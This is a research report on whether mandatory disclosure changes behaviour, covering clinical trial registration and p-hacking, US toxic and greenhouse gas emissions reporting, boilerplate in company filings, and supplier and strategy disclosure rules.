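| Published from 2000, first funded from 2000 | 7 | 1 |

Success was already rare among trials planned before the registry existed. Registration could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes when they later analyzed the data. But the same pattern would appear if existing treatments had become harder to improve on.

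A change in the type of outcome measured probably explains little of the drop. The table shows that about half of the earlier trials judged success by something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which may be easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the later trials did. But half of the earlier trials that counted clinical events also found a benefit.

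The difference was smaller in a much broader sample. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) examined 1,122 randomized trials from all branches of medicine, published in December 2012. Positive findings appeared in 60.9% of the unregistered trials and 52.1% of the registered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and methods, registered trials were 13% less likely to report a positive finding (confidence interval 2% to 22%).

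Odutayo and colleagues' conclusion that there is "little evidence of a difference" seems slightly too dismissive, since the interval excludes zero, but there is good reason to doubt that registration caused the difference. Most of the registered trials had registered more than a month after they started. These late-registered trials were 12% less likely than unregistered trials to report a positive finding, and trials registered on time were 13% less likely. If early registration worked by preventing researchers from picking a convenient outcome, the gap should have been noticeably larger for trials registered on time. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the simpler explanation that researchers who register their trials also run them differently from those who don't.

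### Results just past the threshold

The share of positive trials is a crude sign of p-hacking, because trials of good treatments should be positive. Bunching of p-values just below 0.05 is a better sign. An effective drug will produce many p-values far below 0.05, but its effectiveness wouldn't explain a jump in the number of results exactly at 0.05.

Decker and Ottaviani looked for such a jump in 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials. Among trials registered after they had started, results just on the significant side of the threshold were 54% more common than results just on the other side. This jump came mainly from trials registered more than a tenth of the way through, when researchers had more opportunity to have seen some data. Trials registered by their start date showed no significant jump. Neither group showed a significant jump for secondary outcomes, which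 makes sense because a drug's approval or a paper's acceptance depends much less on them.

Trials that registered early were also more likely to take other precautions, such as having an independent committee monitor the data and keeping patients from knowing which treatment they received. To allow for this, Decker and Ottaviani compared results in a narrow band around the threshold for statistical significance. In that band, 63.3% of results from late-registering trials were significant, and the share was 8.6 percentage points lower for early-registering trials. Adjusting for the other precautions barely changed the gap.

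Decker and Ottaviani also compared trials by the same sponsor, which should remove many differences in money and culture. The gap grew to between 10 and 12 points, but it disappears if the band is half or twice as wide, although the narrower band contains few results and the wider one includes differences unrelated to p-hacking. A sponsor may also employ both careful and careless teams, a difference this comparison would not remove. They acknowledge that they had no natural experiment, partly because officials enforced the registration law too weakly to create one.

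Their sample is also unusual, because only 9.5% of the eligible trials gave an exact p-value for a primary outcome. Fewer than half reported any results. The trials that reported results tended to follow better practices, so p-hacking may be more common among the rest. Looking for bunching at 0.05 also detects only one kind of manipulation. It would miss a researcher who switched to an outcome with a p-value of 0.001.

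#### A longer checklist

Registry entries are short, but SPIRIT, a checklist that leading medical journals have endorsed since 2013, lists 33 items that a trial's protocol should contain, including clear definitions of the outcomes and a plan for the statistical analysis. In *The Unfolding SPIRIT of Science*, Guzman, Jelveh and Kogut tested whether SPIRIT reduced p-hacking. In trials run by companies, they found no significant jump in the number of results at the threshold for statistical significance. They found a large one in trials run by academics, who need publishable results for their careers.

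The jump was smaller in academic trials that began after the checklist appeared. Guzman and colleagues' measure of the difference in density fell from 11.65 to 4.68, though the change was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08).

Trials that began before 2013 but reported afterwards did not improve, as they should have if research had been improving generally. This is the best evidence that planning mattered. The bunching seems to start fading in 2010, but this could still reflect a change in 2013, because each estimate pools four years of trials and the one for 2010 includes some that began in 2013. However, mentions of protocols in medical papers had started rising shortly before the SPIRIT checklist came out, so the checklist may have been part of a trend that was already under way.

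Guzman and colleagues then compared the wording of protocols with that of the checklist. Trials whose protocols were worded more like the checklist had fewer p-values crowded just below 0.05. Careful researchers might already have written that way, so the team ran the same comparison on published papers from before and after 2013. Similar wording was associated with less crowding only in clinical trials published after 2013. This counts against the idea that the wording had always been a mark of careful research, although careful researchers may have been the first to adopt the checklist.

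Even so, 65% of the academic protocols were dated after the trial started, though 89% were dated before the primary completion date. Some of those dated after the start may be later versions of an earlier plan. If the checklist helped, it may have done so mostly by limiting choices during the analysis.

The amount of detail researchers register seems to matter in other fields too. Decker and Ottaviani describe a 2022 study by Brodeur and colleagues of randomized trials in leading economics journals. It found that registration alone made no difference to signs of p-hacking, but trials with a complete analysis plan had fewer of them.

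### Did researchers measure different things?

These studies are mostly about reporting. Registration determines which result counts as the test of the treatment, but researchers can still measure other outcomes. In Decker and Ottaviani's sample, early- and late-registering trials both reported an average of about 2.1 exact p-values for primary outcomes, and the number for secondary outcomes did not differ significantly either. The sample therefore shows no sign that early registration narrowed what researchers measured.

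The trials Kaplan and Irvin reviewed are weak evidence that researchers began measuring more outcomes. All 25 of the later trials reported total deaths, compared with 24 of the 30 earlier ones. But researchers in the earlier trials may have counted deaths without publishing them, and much besides registration had changed.

Missing outcomes are also hard to interpret. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared registry entries with 285 papers in journals on digestive and liver disease. In 21 of the papers, the registered primary outcome was missing. The trial researchers may have measured it and left it out because they disliked the result, or they may never have measured it.

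### Outcomes that change after registration

A registered outcome restricts researchers only if they keep to it or somebody notices when they don't. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) is a review of 89 articles that compared published studies, nearly all of them medical, with their registrations or protocols. It estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and between 50% and 75% in a secondary outcome.

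The changes can be large. One trial in the review registered visual acuity at six months as its primary outcome but published a different one, the share of participants who became short-sighted within three years. Other changes are minor, and some have good reasons that the researchers disclosed. The estimates include all these changes because most of the 89 articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed a change.

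Researchers can edit a ClinicalTrials.gov entry at any time. The site keeps every version, but the entry's main page shows only the latest. A researcher can therefore change the registered outcome to match the paper, and a reader who compares the paper with that page will find no discrepancy.

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used the full edit histories of registry entries to measure how often trials changed their prespecified primary outcomes. They studied 1,746 randomized trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017, and compared the registry entries with the published papers for a random 292 of them.

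| Change to a primary outcome, among 292 trials | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Any change, in the registry or the paper | 55% |
| Major change | 23% |
| Change visible only in the edit history | 14% |

A major change means adding or dropping a primary outcome, or swapping one with a secondary outcome. Of the 161 trials with any change, only 2 had papers that mentioned it. In 36 of all 1,746 trials, researchers made a major change to the registry entry after publishing their results.

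These figures don't measure p-hacking, because a change that researchers make before they see any data may improve a trial. In 66 trials, researchers made a major change between the trial's start and completion. Holst and colleagues also found that entries for company-sponsored trials changed more often than those for other trials, though Guzman and colleagues found less sign of p-hacking in company trials. Company entries may change more often because companies have staff who keep them up to date. Judging the changes also took some interpretation, and the reviewers agreed only moderately when they compared entries with papers.

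The edit history is still useful because it lets outsiders see when a change happened and ask why. A register of planned AI safety tests would need one for the same reason. But few people check the history. Of the 89 articles in the review, only one reported an attempt to get discrepancies corrected, which involved sending 58 letters to journal editors. The review also describes a later trial in which journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies.

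### Who can refuse a trial?

Journals have considerable power over researchers because they can refuse to publish their work. But Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) note in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* that many trials remained unregistered or were registered late after the editors' 2005 registration rule.

Shang and colleagues examined trials published in 12 journals between 2017 and 2021. Ten of the journals require registration, yet the researchers could find no registration for 41 of the 282 trials those journals published (14.5%). *Gut*, a leading journal with no such requirement, published only 2 unregistered trials out of 61, while *Digestive Surgery*, which asks authors for a registration number, published 4 out of 6. The numbers are small, and Shang and colleagues looked up the policies in 2024, so some journals may have adopted theirs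 after publishing the trials. Still, a journal's written rule seems to be a poor indicator of whether anyone applies it.

Journals failed to catch many switched outcomes. Among the trials with a stated primary outcome, 26.7% had a discrepancy with the original registration, and the rate did not differ significantly between more and less prestigious journals.

#### Rare penalties

Researchers follow the US law's registration deadline much more often than its deadline for results. DeVito and Goldacre, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, examined 27,645 trials in January 2021. Researchers had registered 88.4% of them on time. Of the 8,863 trials with results due, researchers had reported results for 39.5% within the year allowed and for 68.8% including late reports.

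A researcher who doesn't register a trial may be unable to publish in a major journal, while one who doesn't post results risks a fine that FDA rarely imposes. The fine can reach $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. But FDA issued its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021, and by April 2023 none of its four notices had led to a fine, according to Decker and Ottaviani. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that FDA had issued eight formal notices by April 2026, along with 232 preliminary notices since 2013.

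In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or hadn't cleared the registry's quality checks. Eight formal notices for 3,000 trials would be about one for every 375. Even if each notice led to a year of maximum fines, or $3.65 million, the average would be under $10,000 per trial. A company with a disappointing result could easily lose more than that by publishing it.

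FDA sent the reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. It said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results submitted. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose which years it examined. DeVito and Goldacre's figure implies that 31.2% of due trials were missing results in 2021. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little sign of progress.

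The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for an FDA law blog, think this is true in a limited number of cases, and more often blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. DeVito and Goldacre's figures give some support to the second explanation. Sponsors with the most registered trials reported 66.5% of results on time, compared with 19.4% for those with the fewest. Large sponsors probably have staff for the paperwork, much as large banks could afford better systems for forecasting loan losses. Reminders might help if disorganization is the main cause, but they will do little to make a company report a failure it is hiding.

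Regulators have recently become more active. In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026). *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency has also begun to enforce its rules on publishing results.

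The National Library of Medicine also checks results before posting them on the registry. DeVito and Goldacre found that 99.1% of trials with posted results had accounted for all the required documents, such as the protocol. Of the overdue trials that had never submitted results, only 3.1% had any of these documents available. The checks may help make submissions complete, but they have no effect on researchers who never submit results.

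## Did emissions reporting change what companies track and emit?

In 1986, Congress required US manufacturers to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release into the air, water and land. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, write that regulators lacked this information and that the National Research Council had concluded the country had no coherent picture of where key toxic chemicals went. Yet the law let companies fill in the form without measuring anything new. A later program for greenhouse gases did require measurement, and the government kept the results private for the first two years. That delay gives researchers a rare chance to study the effects of measurement and publication separately.

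### A form that accepts estimates

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects the forms on toxic chemicals in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The original law covered factories with at least ten full-time employees. A factory must file a form for each listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, such as a cleaning solvent. The fields include the largest amount on site during the year, waste treatment methods, and the quantity that enters the air, water or land. A senior manager must certify that the report is accurate and complete.

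The statute, titled *Toxic chemical release forms* in the U.S. Code, lets a factory use data it already collects under other laws, or "reasonable estimates" where it has no such data. The factory doesn't have to monitor or measure anything that other laws don't already require. All factories must use the same units, but they may choose different methods.

Suppose a paint factory buys 100,000 pounds of solvent, calculates that 94,000 pounds ended up in the paint, and reports that the other 6,000 evaporated. If the paint really contained 95,000 pounds, only 5,000 evaporated, so underestimating the solvent in the paint by about 1% made the factory overstate its release by 20%. The next year, the factory could switch to a rule of thumb that 4% of solvent evaporates. Its reported release would fall by a third, to 4,000 pounds, even if nothing in the factory had changed.

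Congress seems to have foreseen some of this, because the same statute told EPA to commission a study of whether calculations like the first one could be used to assess the reports' accuracy. Government auditors later found that reported air emissions were often inaccurate and too low.

### How much of the decline was real?

Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. Graham and Miller show that most of the drop came early, with releases falling 37% in the first five years and 10% in the next five. EPA officials thought factories had made the quick, cheap changes first, and that a booming economy then made further cuts harder. A switch to more favourable estimates could produce the same pattern, since a factory can gain from the switch only once.

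Other figures from the same forms show less improvement. Factories release only about a tenth of the toxic waste they produce and recycle or treat most of the rest. Total waste rose by 5% between 1991 and 1999, but manufacturing output rose by 48%, so waste per unit of output fell by about 29%. Fewer than a quarter of factories said they had reduced waste at its source in 1999.

Some of the decline had causes unrelated to the form. Air releases fell by 61%, but the Clean Air Act of 1990 had brought new controls on toxic emissions. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the drop in releases to rivers and lakes. One had closed, one was producing less because demand had fallen, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with EPA. In the mid-1990s, factories sent more metal to landfill because a large recycler had raised its prices.

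*Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) describes a telephone survey by the Hampshire Research Institute to find out whether factories' reported reductions in toxic releases were real. The institute asked factories how much of the change came from plant operations and how much from production levels. Staff are in a good position to know when a reduction reflects only a new estimate, though they may not want to admit it.

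The reporting thresholds can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a factory uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases a fifth of it, or 2,080 pounds. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report. The database shows a drop of 2,080 pounds, but releases really fell by only 100. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated this effect in Massachusetts, which has a similar program. According to EPA's summary of the project, thresholds may account for up to 40% of the state's reported decline. If researchers ignore the thresholds and sort factories into four equal groups by reported releases, they may put a factory in the wrong group 45% of the time. That would mislead a manager who used the data to compare her factory with others.

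Still, factories did make some real changes. EPA analyzed projects to reduce toxic waste at its source and found that the average project cut releases by 16% in its first year, after allowing for other influences such as changes in production. But this doesn't show that factories started the projects because of the reporting form.

Companies noticed when outsiders used the data. In 1998, the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that let people rank the polluters in their county. Graham and Miller report that the president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members almost immediately that they would have to cut emissions further.

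Other researchers give more credit to governments than to public embarrassment. A study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, concludes that people have overstated the inventory's effectiveness, and that it most probably worked because state and local governments used the data. The law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* similarly finds that environmental disclosure works best through legal mechanisms, rather than through persuasion or markets.

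It is hard to separate the form's effects from those of other laws. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* explains that leaving out every chemical that another law regulates doesn't solve this, because a refinery that changes its fuel or equipment to satisfy one rule may also release less of a chemical that the rule doesn't cover. The inventory also has no figures from before the form existed, so researchers can't use it to see whether releases were already falling.

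### Two years of measurement without publication

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has stricter rules on measurement. It began in January 2010. In its first year it covered more than 6,200 facilities that together produced about half of US emissions. The most common reporting threshold is 25,000 tons a year of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

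A facility must often report on individual boilers and furnaces, and it must use more demanding methods for larger units. For some small boilers, it multiplies the fuel use in its records by a standard factor. Some of the largest units need a device, costing $25,000 to $75,000, that continuously measures their carbon dioxide emissions. The reports don't require outside verification. EPA checks them electronically and can impose large fines, but it had taken no enforcement action by the time of the main study of the program, *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar 2023).

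EPA published the first year's figures in January 2012, which creates three periods.

| Period | Facilities measure and report to EPA | Public can see the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | No | No |
| 2010–2011 | Yes | No |
| From January 2012 | Yes | Yes |

To estimate the effect of publication, Tomar compared US facilities with Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013. Large Canadian facilities had been publishing their emissions since 2004, so nothing comparable changed for them in 2012. The two countries' economies and energy markets also move closely together. He left out power plants, which already faced detailed reporting requirements, and California, which has its own strict rules. After he allowed for industry trends, gas prices and efficiency rules, emissions at the US facilities fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones.

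Facilities could have cut emissions by producing less or moving production abroad, but the drop was concentrated in industries such as cement, whose production is hard to move. Emissions per unit of output also fell by about 7%, though this result is not statistically significant with the full set of controls. Tomar had no direct output data, so he inferred output from other pollutants. A paper mill, for example, releases certain chemicals when it treats wood, and the amount depends on how much paper it makes rather than how efficiently it burns fuel.

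#### Did measurement alone reduce emissions?

To find the effect of measurement, Tomar needed emissions data for 2008 and 2009, before facilities had to report their emissions. He estimated them from carbon monoxide, which facilities were already reporting to EPA, because burning the same fuel in the same conditions produces carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide in a constant ratio.

Using these estimates, he found no significant change relative to Canada when US facilities began measuring their emissions. They cut emissions by 11.2% after EPA published the data. The 95% confidence interval for the measurement period runs from a fall of 3.1% to a rise of 11%. Measurement could have reduced emissions slightly, but this interval is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one after publication.

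The estimates are rough. When Tomar checked the method on facilities whose emissions he knew, it explained 42% of the variation in their emissions. He also looked at emissions that large companies had voluntarily reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit. The pattern was similar, but with full controls even the drop after publication wasn't statistically significant. Companies that report voluntarily are also unlikely to be typical, a problem that Christensen, Hail and Leuz raise in their review of sustainability reporting.

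Timing is another difficulty. A facility's manager couldn't know its first full-year total until early 2011. If the manager then ordered a more efficient boiler that arrived in 2012, the method would count the savings as an effect of publication. But managers had known since 2009 that EPA would publish their facilities' data, so they also had a reason to cut emissions early, and there is no sign that they did.

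Even if measurement alone had no effect, it may still have been necessary. EPA could hardly have published boiler-level figures that nobody had produced.

### Learning from other facilities' figures

A cement plant manager often knows roughly how much cement a local rival sells, but not how much fuel the rival burns to make it. Once the EPA publishes the rival's emissions, the manager can compare the two plants' emissions per ton of cement. Tomar argues that such comparisons drove much of the fall in emissions.

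His most convincing test uses the delay in publication. In 2012, managers could see other facilities' emissions for 2010 but not for 2011. He ranked facilities by their emissions per unit of output, relative to others in the same industry and state, using each year's data. Facilities that ranked badly on the 2010 data made larger cuts in 2012, but ranking badly on the 2011 data didn't predict cuts. If the worst facilities had just been returning to the average, the more recent ranking should have predicted the cuts better. The test also compares only US facilities, so it doesn't depend on Canada being a good control group.

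The gap in emissions between facilities near the top and bottom of an industry also shrank by 31% relative to Canada. This fits the idea that managers were comparing their emissions with those of other facilities, but the gap could also have shrunk because large facilities cut their emissions for other reasons.

Tomar then looked at companies that often read other companies' financial filings online, reasoning that they would be more likely to look up emissions too. Their facilities cut emissions by about 7 percentage points more than other companies' facilities did. This result comes from a large dataset in which only 60% of the company identifications are correct. In a smaller, more accurate dataset, the difference was similar but not statistically significant.

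The weakest evidence concerns how facilities burn fuel. Each facility's similarity score was the number of processes it shared with comparable facilities divided by the number they used altogether. If two plants use six processes between them and share three, their score is 0.5. From 2010 to 2013, the percentage changes in facilities' scores averaged a rise of about 10%, but the average score barely moved, from 0.281 to 0.276. These results can both be true if the facilities with the lowest scores had the largest percentage gains. Facilities also became slightly more like their cleaner neighbours and slightly less like the dirtier ones. But this test had no Canadian comparison, and facilities that moved towards cleaner neighbours didn't cut their emissions significantly more than the rest.

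These tests show how managers might have found ways to reduce emissions, but not why they wanted to. Investors appear to have had little influence. When EPA proposed the program, it received 766 letters about the rules for burning fuel, mostly from manufacturers who objected to the amount of detail, and none from investors. The share prices of high-emitting companies didn't react clearly to the published data either.

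Politics may have mattered more. Facilities in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut emissions by about 5% more than others, perhaps because their managers worried about future rules. But those states differ from others in many other ways.

### Moving emissions outside the boundary

Power plants, which Tomar excluded, are useful to study because many already had to track their emissions closely, so the program added much less measurement for them. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2022) found that plants covered by the program cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that owned plants on both sides of the 25,000-ton threshold shifted output between them, and the improvement doesn't hold for the company as a whole.

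If a company has one plant that emits 30,000 tons a year and another that emits 15,000, only the first has to report.

| | Large plant (reports) | Small plant (exempt) | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30,000 tons | 15,000 tons | 45,000 tons |
| After shifting output | 26,000 tons | 19,000 tons | 45,000 tons |
| After shifting output, if the small plant is less efficient | 26,000 tons | 20,000 tons | 46,000 tons |

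The published figure falls by 13% in both cases, while the company's total stays the same or rises. Every number in the report is accurate. The missing emissions come from a plant the template doesn't cover, so measuring the large plant more carefully would not reveal the problem.

Given this finding, some of the 7.9% drop in other industries may also reflect production moving to smaller plants. Tomar's test for production that is hard to move abroad wouldn't necessarily detect a move to a smaller plant nearby. He finds that facilities that later left the program cut their emissions by 33.2%. Some were probably winding down, while others may have shrunk below the threshold as their owners expanded elsewhere.

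A rule that covers whole companies leaves less room for this kind of shift. From 2013, the United Kingdom required its listed companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that the affected companies reduced their emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. Tomar gives the paper's estimate as 14%, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Gross margins didn't change significantly, which suggests that the cuts weren't prohibitively expensive.

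Downar and colleagues used emissions data that were already public through the European carbon market, so companies had been measuring these emissions before the UK rule. The new rule mainly put the information where investors and directors were more likely to see it. Together with the power plant findings, this is good evidence that disclosure can have a real effect without much new measurement. But a company can shift emissions across borders too, and data from European sites don't cover its factories in Asia.

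### What happened inside companies?

The greenhouse gas program almost certainly led to some new measurement, because the rules prescribe methods and most of the facilities had never published such figures. It is unclear how much, since a facility that only had to multiply its fuel use by a standard factor may have needed just an afternoon of spreadsheet work.

None of these studies counts the carbon accountants that companies hired or the software they bought, as Kim and colleagues and Gelsomin tried to do for accounting rules. The closest evidence is Tomar's finding that US companies' capital spending rose by 2.5% of their assets relative to Canadian companies after EPA published the data. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $25 million, enough to buy more than 300 of the most expensive emissions monitors, so most of the money must have gone to something else. Better boilers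 and furnaces are a plausible guess, but the figure covers all investment, including projects unrelated to emissions.

The evidence that managers used the data is stronger, though still indirect. The 2010 rankings predicted cuts and the newer ones didn't, which is hard to explain unless somebody was looking at the published figures. The study can't show whether that was an engineer, an outside consultant or a head office deciding which plants to upgrade.

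The results also provide little evidence about emissions from a company's suppliers, which some newer templates cover, including the EU's sustainability standards. A company can meter its own chimneys but not its suppliers', so it may estimate their emissions by multiplying what it spends by an industry average. For example, if it buys steel for $800,000 and the industry average is 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar, it reports 1,600 tons. If it switches to cleaner steel that costs $1 million, its estimate rises to 2,000 tons, even though its real emissions have fallen. A manager who relied on this estimate would choose the dirtier steel, and the company could report it every year without learning anything about its suppliers.

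### The program in late 2026

In September 2025, EPA proposed to end most greenhouse gas reporting. Oil and gas facilities would stop reporting until 2034, except for local gas distributors, which would stop permanently (EPA, 2025). About 8,200 large emitters must report under the current rules (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*).

The duty to report still exists, but EPA has postponed the deadline for 2025 emissions twice. In February 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it from March to October. In October, EPA moved it again, to March 10, 2027, while it continues to reconsider the program, according to a notice on its reporting site (EPA, 2026).

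The EPA said in a statement quoted by Utility Dive that the program has "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". That is hard to reconcile with a 7.9% fall in emissions, although the power plant study gives some reason to think the benefit is smaller than it looks.

Many companies that have to report don't want the program to disappear. *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a note from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says that numerous industry comments asked EPA to keep at least part of it. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, reports that the oil and gas industry has tried to save the program while weakening its methane rules. Companies feared that a recent revision of those rules would make them disclose much higher emissions. This is the paint factory's problem in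 reverse, because a better method can make a company look worse even if it pollutes no more than before.

Nobody can yet say whether companies would keep measuring their emissions without the federal reporting requirement, because EPA hasn't removed it. Some would have to continue under state programs, which Beveridge & Diamond expect to maintain or expand their requirements. Others would still track the fuel they buy because they pay for it, and could calculate much of their carbon dioxide emissions from those records. A company that stops looking for methane leaks, however, may never know how much it is losing.

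If EPA ends the program, researchers could compare facilities in states that keep their own reporting rules with similar facilities elsewhere. They would need to look at both what facilities still measure and what they emit. A cement plant might keep every meter running but lose access to its rivals' figures, which Tomar's results suggest were the more useful part of the program.

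## When does a template produce standard wording and little else?

A company doesn't need to find anything out to fill in a template field if it can use boilerplate, which is standard text that could appear in any organization's report and contains little information about the one filing it. A company that has to describe its main risks can copy a great deal, but a cement plant can't fill in its emissions form by copying a rival's, because the two plants burn different amounts of fuel.

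### Counting standard phrases

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) used software to analyze 75,991 annual reports by US companies from 1996 to 2013.

| Feature | What the software counts | Median report |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies that year | 29% of words |
| Stickiness | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 67% of words |
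| Redundancy | Words in sentences that appear more than once in the same report | 6% of words |
| Specificity | Names of people, places and organizations, plus times and numbers | 51 per 1,000 words |

Suppose a valve maker writes, "The loss of key employees could harm our business." That sentence counts as boilerplate because many other companies use much the same words. The company also writes, "Our Leeds factory makes 60% of our valves, and its lease ends in March 2027," which contains a place, a percentage and a date. If it repeats this second sentence next year, the sentence will count as sticky, though it may still be true and worth knowing. A high score for boilerplate or stickiness is a reason to suspect that a text is empty, but doesn't prove it.

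The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000 over the period, and the amounts of boilerplate and sticky text both tripled. Dyer and colleagues sorted the text into 150 topics and found that three accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and estimates of what assets are currently worth. New rules had expanded all three. Companies for which a rule was less relevant often responded with passages especially full of boilerplate, although they tailored the text on asset values more.

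Companies that use standard wording can still make real internal changes, such as assessing their internal controls as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required. Longer reports also don't always contain more boilerplate. *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2014) studied over 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the US. When countries made international accounting standards mandatory, annual reports got longer but boilerplate fell.

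### Why companies keep writing vague warnings

Since 2005, the SEC has required US companies to list their most significant risks, and it tells them to be concise and specific. But companies can also use the list as a legal defense, because a 1995 law gives them some protection from shareholder lawsuits over a wrong forecast if they published "meaningful" warnings alongside it.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) tests whether judges and the SEC reward the concise, specific warnings that official guidance asks for. In 144 lawsuits, judges were less likely to find vague warnings inadequate than specific ones. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness lowered the probability of that finding by 13.7%. The same move in length lowered it by 7.6%, though this result is weaker after controlling for the topics covered. One judge called Motorola's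 risk factors extensive and specific, noting that they ran to more than eight pages. Another approved a company's warnings partly because they were almost identical to wording an appeals court had already accepted.

In a sample of 200 SEC letters criticizing companies' risk factor disclosures, the most common complaint was a lack of specific detail. But the SEC was slightly less likely to write to a company whose wording resembled that of others in its industry. It asked companies to add a risk in 57 of the letters and to remove a risk in only 7. A director at one of the four largest audit firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of clients' risk factors and SEC letters, which it can use to predict whether a draft will prompt a letter.

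These are correlations, and the vaguer sections may have been better in some way the study didn't measure. Still, companies have a clear incentive to be vague. A warning that "a cyberattack could disrupt our business" may help protect a company that has never tested its defences. A warning about one outdated server covers only that server, and the company has to know about the problem before it can write one.

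Investors learn something from risk factors. The study cites Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), who found that more specific risk factors drew stronger market reactions and helped analysts assess risk, and Gaulin (2017), who found that risk factors can predict trouble at the company. But Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2018) found that the market's response to unexpected risk factors had weakened. Managers may have known about the risks all along, so none of these findings shows that they learned anything.

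Tucker, Smelcer and Xia defend boilerplate in *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on their analysis of 23,828 US mutual fund prospectuses from 2011 to 2022. Funds reused about 80% of the language on strategy and risk each year, and those that changed their wording most also made the largest changes to their investments. New wording has to get past lawyers, compliance staff and directors, so a fund has little reason to change it unless its strategy has changed. This makes the standard text a useful baseline for readers and suggests that it reflects what the fund does. But the wording seems to follow the investments, so the analysis is not evidence that writing a prospectus changes how anyone invests.

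### Supplier checks in California

Some narrative rules have changed what companies do. A California law of 2010 requires large retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state to describe what they do about forced labour and human trafficking among their suppliers. They must cover risk assessment, supplier audits, certification, internal accountability and training, but the law doesn't require them to do any of these things.

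*The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* found that companies subject to the law increased their checks on suppliers. The suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15% and their labour-law violations declined, according to HKU Business School's summary of the study, *Power to the Stakeholders*. Some companies dropped bad suppliers, and some took on better ones. Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, a brief that appears to describe the same research, reports a sample of 1,500 companies between 2005 and 2016.

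The response was stronger at companies that faced more pressure from campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders, and where the law did more to make reports comparable. Ratings of human rights performance often rely partly on what companies publish about themselves, so some of the 15% could reflect better reporting by suppliers. The fall in violations makes it unlikely that better reporting explains all of it. She's study is also unusual in offering evidence on the second level of change, because a company that checks a supplier is collecting information.

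### Strategy reports in Britain

In 2010, the UK's Financial Reporting Council told companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market to explain in their annual reports their strategy and how they create value over the long term. Companies could opt out if they gave a reason. Sceptics had good reason to expect uninformative statements, since a strategy is vague and hard for outsiders to verify.

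Park (2024), in *The Impact of Performance Reporting on Investment Behavior*, compared 100 of these companies with companies on AIM, the exchange's junior market, where the rule didn't apply. Between 2008 and 2013, the average number of operational and strategic measures in the most prominent parts of the report rose from 2.6 to 6.3 on the Main Market and from 1.6 to 2.8 on AIM. Optos, which makes retinal imaging devices, reported how many it had installed and set targets for the following year. *Annual Report Management Commentary Articulating Strategy and Business Model*, a separate study that looks for phrases from strategy textbooks, also finds a shift in reporting after the rule.

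Investment in intangibles, such as research, software and patents, rose by 5.6% of assets relative to AIM companies. Investment in buildings and equipment didn't change significantly. Park found two likely reasons. Companies that wrote more about operations and strategy attracted more long-term investors, and their chief executives' pay came to depend less on short-term earnings. In 2008 the housebuilder Taylor Wimpey based its chief executive's pay on profit and shareholder returns, and by 2013 it had added its order book, energy use and customer service. If the reporting rule prompted that change, it is evidence of the third level, because the board was using the measures to set pay.

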